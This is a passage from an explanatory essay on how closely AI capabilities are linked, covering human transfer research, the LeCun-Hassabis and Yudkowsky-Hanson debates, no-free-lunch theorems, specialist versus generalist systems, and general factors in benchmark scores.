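Whichever theory is right, differences among people are weak evidence about the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Statistical methods of this kind can detect only things that vary. If every car in a town had the same engine, differences in their speed would come from their tyres and loads, and studying those differences would not reveal that engines affect speed. Conversely, good schooling may raise all of a child's scores, but it would not enable a chimpanzee to learn physics. Yudkowsky treats the human general factor as minor evidence and relies mainly on the comparison between species.

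### Does learning one skill improve another?

If different tasks involve some of the same mental work, we might expect practising one to improve the others. Psychologists call this near transfer when the skills are closely related, such as driving two models of car, and far transfer when they are loosely related, such as Latin and mathematics. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) combined the results of experiments in which children learned chess or music, or trained their working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time).

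Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, but clever people may be more likely to take up chess. Experiments avoid this problem by comparing trained children with a control group. A passive control group does nothing special, while an active one does some other new activity to account for the effects of excitement and raised expectations. The table shows the average gains in other cognitive and academic skills, in standard deviations. A gain of 0.2 would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

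| Training | All studies | Passive control group | Active control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not given | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The benefits almost vanished in the better-designed comparisons. Working memory training did produce near transfer, improving performance on other memory tasks with an effect of 0.44 even against active controls. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, later combined 14 meta-analyses that covered nearly 22,000 people and included video games and exercise games. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12. It fell to 0.00 when they used only active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

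The finding on music is disputed. According to *Cognitive enrichment through art*, Román-Caballero and colleagues looked only at children who were learning an instrument and found an average benefit of 0.26, including gains in literacy and short-term memory but not in general intelligence or mathematics. Years of schooling do seem to raise intelligence scores, and a review that Henrich and Muthukrishna cite calls education the most reliable known way to raise them. Broad education may therefore improve general intelligence in a way that a few weeks of memory exercises cannot, though schools also teach some of the skills that the tests measure.

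These results are compatible with general intelligence, but they show that it does not make skills transfer freely. A generally intelligent mind can learn a new domain, but the learning takes time. A physicist can become a biologist, as no chimpanzee can, but will need years to learn about cells, organisms and laboratory methods. Expertise consists largely of specific knowledge. For example, a chess master recognises tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces, and this knowledge does not help with biology.

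As with language models, the measured distance between two fields depends on the starting point. If we count from birth, the physicist has already done much of the learning that biology requires by learning to talk, read and calculate, but a physics degree saves much less of the learning that remains after school. The years a physicist needs to learn biology are also a poor guide to AI, because people have to read one book at a time, whereas a developer can include both physics and biology in a single training run.

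### Do people underestimate what tasks have in common?

Yudkowsky argues that people should already expect tasks to have more in common than they appear to. He relies on the rule of probability that if you can predict which way new evidence will move your opinion on average, you should move it now. He also suggests that people underestimate what tasks have in common because they pay attention to differences between people, which matter socially, and overlook the abilities that all humans share.

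The rule is sound, but it applies only if future findings will point mostly in one direction, and past findings have been mixed. Some tests that look closely related, such as repeating a list of digits forwards and backwards, often correlate only modestly, while some that look unrelated correlate highly. Far transfer is a clearer case of people overestimating a connection. Parents, teachers and a multibillion-dollar brain-training industry expected practice at one task to improve many others, but it did not do so in careful experiments.

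The same psychology could also make tasks look more alike than they are. People see and walk without effort, so they may not notice how much specialised machinery these abilities need. Roboticists discovered this when computers mastered chess long before robots could walk well, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to distrust our impressions of how similar two tasks are, but it does not show that tasks are usually more alike than they look.

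### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers argued publicly over whether humans have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. For example, he said people are bad at chess because they cannot remember enough possible sequences of moves.

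Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain can in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that a species that evolved to hunt and gather had invented chess.

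LeCun and three colleagues responded in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which argues that humans are neither universal nor general. Even if a brain could compute anything in principle, its limited time, memory and attention mean it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, since a program that plays much better is not particularly hard to write. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that no single method is best for every problem. Yet they agree that humans can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things".

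Much of this dispute is about words. Both sides accept that people can learn many things and that no finite mind can learn everything well. Hassabis calls this ability general, and LeCun does not. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they define a field's goal, because aiming to imitate humans would leave out useful tasks that humans can't do. That is a reason to choose the word carefully, but it doesn't change what people can learn.

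Some of the disagreement is factual. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do worse at each task than a specialized system. Experiments could test this. LeCun also doubts that language models alone can reach human-level ability, while Hassabis is more optimistic about current methods.

Neither LeCun's main point nor Hassabis's settles how far apart two particular capabilities are. Humans may handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, but that fraction includes programming, biology and deception, which could still be close together. The ability to compute anything in principle doesn't make learning quick, either. An old home computer with enough added memory has that ability too, but it learns nothing by itself. Goldfeder and colleagues propose judging AI by how fast it acquires new skills, which is close to measuring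 practical distance directly.

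## Do general methods beat specialised ones?

If Goldfeder and colleagues are right that specialist systems are the best route to most skills, developers will build them one at a time, and a system with one skill may be far from having another. If generalist systems are the best route, a single training run will produce many skills together, including some the developers did not particularly want.

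Developers can use a general method to build systems for many kinds of problem, whereas a generalist system handles many kinds of problem itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a general method, because the same learning program mastered chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). But the researchers trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. So even if general methods always beat specialised ones, AI capabilities could still be far apart.

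### Hanson, Drexler and the case for specialists

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on Overcoming Bias, a blog where both wrote, mainly about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Much of the argument was about how far intelligence depends on architecture (the basic design of a mind) and how far on content (the particular knowledge and skills it has built up).

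Hanson thought content mattered far more. He took the idea partly from Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, a 1980s program that tried to improve its own methods. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He then started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts by hand until the system knew enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, found this reasonable and admired the size and scope of what Cyc had collected.

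Hanson gave more reasons in Overcoming Bias' *Debating Yudkowsky*, after he and Yudkowsky debated live in 2011. Research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements, and that widely useful improvements are rare and usually need many small ones to support them. He argued that because intelligence covers nearly every mental task, an insight that improved all of it at once would be extraordinarily rare. He also pointed to Watson, the IBM system that had just won *Jeopardy!* by combining many modest techniques on cheaper hardware. He later told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general.

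On this view, an AI lawyer needs legal content and an AI engineer needs engineering content, so progress on one does little for the other. But Lenat also held that the more one knows, the faster one can learn. If so, a large enough body of content would itself make new skills faster to acquire.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, reached a similar view for different reasons. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, including one that develops new services. Drexler also proposes this as a safer way to build AI. Two of his factual claims bear on the distance between capabilities: that training a system hard for a task sharpens its focus on that task, and that developers can best build broad abilities by combining well-focused ones. According to LessWrong's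 summary, he predicts that the services together would have the abilities of a general agent before anyone could build such an agent as a single system.

Drexler argues that a specialised AI can have broad knowledge and still do a narrow job. A translator, for example, works better if it knows about the world. This makes his case for specialised systems more plausible, but it weakens the case that different capabilities are far apart, because a translator that already knows chemistry may need little training to become a chemistry assistant.

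### Yudkowsky's replies

In *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky saw Hanson's fondness for Cyc as a sign that they had "extremely different pictures of how intelligence works". He argued that intelligence is the ability to learn things, and that an AI with a long list of stored facts may have hardly any of it. He proposed replacing every English word in an AI's database with a meaningless label to see what the AI could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before, but most of Cyc's apparent knowledge would vanish, because its facts about engineers meant something only to the people who read the word "engineer".

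Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture consists mostly of deep insights. One such insight is that a mind should look for causes in its environment, which helps with any subject that involves causes. If such insights account for most of intelligence, a system that has them should learn law and engineering in largely the same way.

Nine years later, Yudkowsky (2017) claimed in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that a new Go program gave his view some support. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned from expert games and used separate networks to choose moves and judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used one network, with no expert games and no hand-made description of good play. It reached superhuman strength after three days of playing against itself. Removing centuries of human Go knowledge, the kind of content that Hanson expected to slow AI down, had made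 the program play better.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Large software systems still combine such tools in complicated ways, and he saw no reason to expect a mind to be different. Go also suits self-play unusually well because, unlike in medicine, the rules are complete and a computer can play millions of games and score each one perfectly. Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, so the program mainly showed that a simple method could replace a great deal of content in one domain.

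### How the debate has aged

Language models have since provided a more direct test of the two views. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of predictions from the debate, sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc, which modern systems far surpass without using any of its facts. Hanson also expected AIs to use Cyc's orderly database well before they could use ordinary human writing, but language models learned from ordinary writing first.

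The reviewer sides with Hanson on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. But the modern boom in neural networks began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that its designers could make much larger by training it on graphics processors. Hanson also predicted that AI designs would become standardised, making it easier for projects to share improvements. Most leading systems now use one design, the transformer, and a better transformer helps with speech, images and text. The reviewer thinks Hanson did slightly better overall.

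Yudkowsky later wrote that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own was, because systems that generalise needed such simple architectures. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Yudkowsky's AlphaGo Zero essay, similarly wrote that with the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, a simple, standard design with a great deal of computing power had beaten many specialised programs, even without fine-tuning.

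Language models have a fairly simple architecture, as Yudkowsky expected, but they also hold a vast amount of content, which Hanson thought essential. The way they acquired that content matters most for how close together their capabilities are. Hanson expected people to build up content piece by piece, with much of it specific to one subject. Pretraining instead adds law, chemistry and programming to one network in a single run.

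Drexler's account needs the same correction. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets his 2019 report as suggesting that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, though its author acknowledges that Drexler may not have meant this. Developers now usually adapt a foundation model, one that has already had broad pretraining. A company may still sell separate legal and medical services, but if both use the same model, they have much the same abilities.

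### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem against general intelligence. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996. Suppose a learner must sort four objects into two classes and has seen the correct answer for three. The fourth could belong to either class, and if both are equally likely, any guess is right half the time, however clever the learner. Wolpert showed that this holds for any number of objects. Averaged equally over every possible way of labelling them, every learner gets half of the unseen ones right.

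Wolpert and Macready, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, proved a matching result for methods that search for the best of many options. For any two search methods a and b,

Σ_f P(d given f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d given f, m, b)

Here f is one way of scoring every option, m is the number of different options the method has tried, and d is the series of scores it has found. The sum covers every possible f. If method a finds good options faster than method b on some problems, b must be faster by the same amount overall on others.

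The no-free-lunch result depends on averaging over every possible problem, and most of those are nonsense. Igel and Toussaint (2004) discuss a sharper version in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*. If every problem in a set is equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any problem's scores among the options always gives another problem in the set.

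Real problems hardly ever form such a set. Changing one street in a delivery route usually changes its length only slightly, so a search method can improve a good route with small adjustments. Shuffling the lengths among the routes would destroy this pattern, but delivery companies don't face the shuffled versions. Igel and Toussaint report that sets closed under permutation are a negligible share of all possible sets.

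Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, made a similar case for learning. Almost all random data are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the data could produce them. For a random string x of n bits,

P(K(x) ≤ n − k) ≤ 2^(1 − k)

where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x. The chance that a program could save 20 bits or more is therefore less than one in 500,000. Real data compress easily because they contain patterns. Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks also favour simple patterns, sometimes even before training. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, rearranged the numbers as if they were pixels, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks learned to predict the correct answers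 well, although the "images" had no spatial structure at all.

This counters the claim that every domain needs its own learning method. It doesn't show that one trained network can cover many domains, because Goldblum and colleagues still trained a separate network for each table. A better argument for Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction is that any real system has limited size and training, so learning to fold laundry may use up resources that could have gone towards proteins. Experiments would have to show whether this loss outweighs any benefit from shared skills.

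### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for general methods is *The Bitter Lesson* by Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods which make use of more computing power win in the end, by a large margin. Researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first. But progress then levels off, and eventually a rival approach overtakes it by using far more computing for search or learning. Sutton thinks the cause is the steadily falling price of computing, which researchers tend to ignore because it changes little during a single project.

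Sutton gives four examples. Many chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and were dismayed when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that learn from images replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

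Sutton's lesson is about methods, and has little bearing on whether one system should do many things. Developers could follow it fully and still build many specialised systems. Deep Blue is a standard example of a narrow system, yet Sutton counts its victory as a win for general methods. Both descriptions are correct, because search is a general technique and Deep Blue could use it only for chess.

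Sutton's lesson has limits even as advice about methods. Extra computing helps less when there is little data and no simulator to practise in. Some built-in knowledge has also survived. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Language models are also an awkward case, because they use enormous amounts of computing but learn first from what people have written. Sutton has argued in interviews that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake them.

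### Where specialists still lead

AlphaZero's results in board games are the clearest success for a general method. According to DeepMind's 2018 paper in *Science*, AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest. Stockfish's developers later added a small neural network to the program, which has won most of the major computer chess championships since.

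Generalist systems were far weaker at chess than specialised ones. OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for general-purpose models in August 2025, and Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, guessed that it played at a rating of about 1,200, the level of a casual player. The best chess programs have ratings above 3,500. The models' training data included many chess books, but they had much less practice at playing than a chess program. More training might close much of this gap, but developers have little reason to pay for it when a free chess program already plays better than any human.

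DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 round of CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable with laboratory measurement. Its designers built in a lot of knowledge about proteins, including how related proteins in different species have changed together. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, relied less on this built-in knowledge and also covered DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. It beat many tools made for just one of those types of molecule. The broader system therefore did better within this family of problems, although it still could not do unrelated tasks such as holding a conversation.

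A specialised model from Google DeepMind led hurricane forecasting in 2026. It was trained on decades of global weather records and data from nearly 5,000 past storms. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry reported that it had predicted storms' paths up to 30% better than the official US forecasts at five days in the season up to September 6. It roughly matched them on storm strength. These comparisons are with human forecasters and other weather models, so they don't show how well a generalist could do with the same data and training.

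A small specialist can also beat a large generalist. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that links them and applies it to a new grid. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a network with only 7 million parameters to improve its answer over many passes (*Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks*, 2025). It solved 45% of the first set of puzzles and 8% of a harder set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger generalist, solved 37% and 5%.

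This network was specialised even for a puzzle solver. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate versions for Sudoku and mazes, and the ARC version trained on the example grids from the test puzzles, so it could not solve a new puzzle without more training. Some general models also did better. The same paper lists Grok 4, another very large model, at 67% and 16%, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was solving more than half of the harder set.

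### Where generalists took over

General AI systems overtook specialised ones within a year at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In 2024, DeepMind entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, whereas pupils have two sessions of four and a half hours.

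In 2025 a version of Google's general model Gemini, called Deep Think, scored 35 points and reached the gold-medal standard. It read the olympiad problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the time limit. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score. Google had given its model extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems. The general model was therefore partly specialised, but it did not need a separate design for geometry or translation of the problems.

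*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares specialised and general systems more closely. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, OpenAI gave a general reasoning model extra training in programming and a hand-designed strategy. The resulting system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, and used hand-written rules to choose up to 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

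The later model o3 scored 396 on the same problems within the normal limit and without the hand-made strategy. It had learned some useful tactics by itself, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one. This fits Sutton's pattern well. But o3 was also a newer model trained with more reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how much the hand-made strategy would have added to o3, or how o1-ioi would have done with equal training.

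The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is a much harder test than any contest. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's general model, Claude. The newsletter *Understanding AI* covered it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided the approach, and the proof took 17 million lines of Lean. After several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The result shows that a general model can contribute at the top of a field, where one might have expected to need a specialised one.

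### Which problems favour which kind of system

The contests differ in the form their problems take and in how much outside knowledge helps to solve them.

| Contest | Leader | Form of the problem | Use of outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Specialist | Board positions | Almost none |
| Protein structure | Specialist | Chemical sequences and shapes | Mostly molecular biology |
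| Hurricane paths | Specialist | Grids of weather measurements | Mostly weather |
| ARC puzzles | Generalist, though a tiny specialist beat some generalists in 2025 | Coloured grids | Little |
| Olympiad mathematics | Generalist since 2025 | Text and formulas | Moderate |
| Contest programming | Generalist by 2025 | Text and code | Moderate |
| Riemann hypothesis | Generalist | Text and formal proof | Very wide |

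Specialised models do better than general ones when the data is unlike language and a developer can get enough of it for the task. A weather model can learn from decades of measurements, and a Go program can create its own practice games. Training on unrelated text, such as legal writing, wouldn't help either of them much. General models do better when people state the problem and the answer in words, formulas or code, because pretraining has already taught the model to handle all three.

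Having a computer check the answers doesn't clearly favour general or specialised systems. It made self-play possible in Go, and it also let general models improve at programming through reinforcement learning. Specialised systems are cheaper, so a chess program that runs on a phone will remain useful even if a general model in a data centre one day plays better.

Investment may explain some of the pattern. AI companies spend far more on general models than anyone spends on a specialist in olympiad geometry, so a generalist's win doesn't prove that its design was more efficient, and an equally expensive specialist might have won. But developers' choices about what to build matter as much as efficiency for predicting which skills will arrive together. The record suggests that mathematics and programming will usually arrive in the same systems, while skill at predicting hurricanes is a poor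 guide to a system's other skills.

### Generalists that use specialist tools

A generalist doesn't have to learn a skill if it can use a system that already has it. A language model that can run programs could download Stockfish, pass it each position and play chess better than any human. It might still be unable to explain why the moves are good. In practice, the model would be only a few minutes' work away from superhuman chess, even though its own abilities have almost nothing in common with Stockfish's.

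Mathematicians' use of Lean is similar. Alpöge found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, but Lean, a specialised program that cannot invent proofs, checked it more reliably than any human reader could check a proof of that length. A biologist's AI assistant could likewise call AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape. The assistant would still need to know some biology to choose a useful protein, understand the result and notice when the prediction was unreliable.

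Drexler's services and the generalist systems of 2026 are compatible here, since one general model can coordinate many specialists. If no suitable specialist exists, the model may be able to write or train one, as Yudkowsky allowed. How close a system is to a new skill then depends on what it can access as well as what it has learned. The same model may gain a skill within minutes if it has internet access and the right software, but need a long training run if it has neither.

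## Why do AI systems that do well on one test do well on most?

A general-purpose language model that beats its rivals at mathematics usually beats them at programming and science too, much as the pupils in Spearman's data who did well in French tended to do well in English. This may be because the skills lie close together, so that a model that gains one has nearly gained the others. But it may also be because the companies that build the best models are working on all of these skills at once.

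### Correlations and principal components

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. A negative correlation means that models that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. AI researchers often use rank correlation, which compares only how the models rank on each test.

Squaring the ordinary correlation between two sets of scores gives the share of the variation in one that the other can account for. In Spearman's data, French and English marks correlated at 0.67, so English marks account for about 45% of the variation in French marks (0.67² ≈ 0.45). Arbital's *General intelligence* gives this share as 67%, which is the correlation before squaring.

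Twelve tests make 66 pairs, which is too many to examine one at a time. Principal component analysis instead finds the weighted sum of all the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum is the first principal component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the total variation is

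share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The first principal component accounts for about 81% of the variation in scores when 12 tests correlate with one another at 0.79, compared with 8% when they are unrelated. A large first component therefore mostly reflects a high average correlation and adds little evidence of an underlying ability. Factor analysis, a related method, first removes the variation specific to each test, so its percentages refer to a smaller total.

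### How strongly AI test scores agree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared fewer than 20 benchmarks, with at least five models in common between every pair. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. This means that models' rankings in mathematics predict their rankings in coding almost as well as a second coding test would.

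Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to a larger collection of results, covering benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captures about half the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, so a model scores highly on it by doing well on nearly every benchmark.

The second component was much smaller, and barely distinguishable from what random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of long computer tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The analyst saw the connection to Claude only after a colleague pointed it out.

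Other studies find an even larger common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor accounted for almost 70% of the variation, with signs of up to two smaller factors.

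Earlier, much weaker models also showed this pattern. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) analysed 1,232 models on 22 tests and another 88 models on 10 tests. One factor accounted for about 85% of the variation in both groups. Ilić and Gilles Gignac published a later version in 2024 with 591 models and 12 tests, for which Krakauer (2026) reports a share of 66% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Both the models and the tests had changed, so the drop doesn't show that AI had become less general. Ilić and Gignac also considered whether the factor reflected achievement (what a model has absorbed) more than intelligence.

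Krakauer notes that the first component typically captures 40 to 60% of the variation in human test scores. Psychologists usually compare people of similar age, while an AI leaderboard may include models released years apart, so a higher share for AI doesn't show that AI is more general than people. A school that gave the same tests to every pupil from five to eighteen would also find that nearly all the variation lay along one dimension.

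### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because the scores agree so well, Epoch AI combines them into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who adapted it from the statistics of school examinations:

score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C.
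- α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty.
- σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

When a model's capability score (ECI) equals a benchmark's difficulty, its predicted score on that benchmark is 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models with an ECI near its difficulty, but almost all much weaker models would score close to zero on it.

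A computer estimates C, D and α by searching for the values that best reproduce all the scores together. Models that took several tests link the benchmarks, so we can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a value means nothing by itself, according to its *FAQ*.

The formula has only one C for each model, so it treats capability as a single quantity. Ho and colleagues say this is "of course not the case", but they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. They fitted it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. One number therefore summarizes a language model's results well, but the fit doesn't explain why.

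### One deep ability or many separate efforts

Epoch AI's essay on the Claude component offers two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve that ability, which raises scores on all the tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes different work to improve, but scores still rise together because customers want all of the abilities and developers work on them all.

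The difference matters for safety because in a contingent world, a developer could keep a model from becoming good at hacking by not working on hacking. That wouldn't work in a deep world, where the model would get better at hacking whenever it got better at anything.

The Claude component is some evidence for a contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and long computer tasks, and its models became very good at them without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. According to the essay, stronger evidence is that developers spend large sums on training tasks for particular industries, which would make little sense if general training were enough. The essay acknowledges that developers might be spending this money even though such training also carries over well to other tasks.

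Claude's gap in mathematics may have been closing by May 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general ECI in mathematics, closer than earlier Claude models. Recent Claude models still did better at software engineering than expected from their general ECI. It isn't possible to tell from the scores whether any catching up in mathematics came from extra training on it or from progress elsewhere that carried over.

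Pretraining suggests a third explanation. A larger network that reads more text may improve at chemistry and law in the same training run, even if neither skill helps with the other. The developer still gets both skills from one piece of work, as in the deep world. Some rival accounts of the human general factor similarly explain correlated scores without a single underlying ability.

### How release dates can produce a general factor

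A toy model shows that unrelated skills can correlate strongly just because both improve over time. Let t be a model's release date in years, and suppose that developers improve contract drafting and chemistry separately, by one point a year each:

contract score = t + noise₁

chemistry score = t + noise₂

The noise is whatever makes one model better or worse than others of its date. It is equally large for both skills, but the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other. The scores have only the date in common, so

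correlation = var(t) / (var(t) + var(noise))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their average.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. If release dates have a standard deviation of 2 years, the correlation is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. For models released closer together, with a standard deviation of half a year, it is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2, even though the skills are equally unrelated in both cases.

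With 12 unrelated skills of this kind, the first component would capture 82% of the variation in the wide sample and 27% in the narrow one. The 82% figure is as high as most that researchers have reported for real models, so a large general factor isn't by itself evidence against a contingent world.

Real scores depend heavily on when a model was released. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), estimated overall capability had a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. That yearly rise is more than two thirds of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. One test in Epoch AI's benchmark comparison covers models from 2019 to 2025, and the 2025 models would score higher than the earlier ones on almost any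 test.

### What remains after adjusting for date and size

If the skills were correlated only because of date, adjusting for date would remove the correlations. Three studies have made this adjustment or a similar one.

Krakauer used 19 models and five benchmarks, and subtracted from each model's score the score that a straight-line trend predicted for its release date. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) made a similar adjustment for 96 versions of recent models on 12 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford thesis, adjusted instead for size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The thesis covered 4,395 models and 19 sets of questions on subjects such as sarcasm, dates and logical deduction.

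| Study | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | Average correlation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | Largest factor's share of common variation | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Model size | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The agreement between tests shrank in all three studies, but most of it remained. Zhu's estimate of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

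The correlations that remain after adjusting for date don't establish a deep general ability either. In the same month, a company may release its best model and a university may release a small one. The company's model will be better at nearly everything because the company had more computing power, data and staff. Adjusting for date leaves these differences in place. It can also remove too much, because a real general ability would have grown over time, and Zhu acknowledges that the adjustment takes out real progress.

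Kearns argues that the general factor is mainly a stand-in for model size. In the simplest analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared across the tests. When the analysis included size and assumed that scores rise along an S-shaped curve, three factors replaced it, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. However, an analysis that assumed the curve but left out size produced almost the same three factors, so the assumed curve, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the general factor.

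The three factors also rose at different model sizes. Counting and simple formulas improved first. Sarcasm and everyday reasoning about causes came next, and keeping track of objects through several steps appeared mostly in the largest models. So even skills that all improve with model size can reach a useful level at different times.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that AI skills have begun to separate. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation on five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. For the period that began with reasoning models in September 2024, it accounted for 64% of the variation on four of the benchmarks, although only four models had all the scores. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising in different things, such as programming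 or long chains of reasoning.

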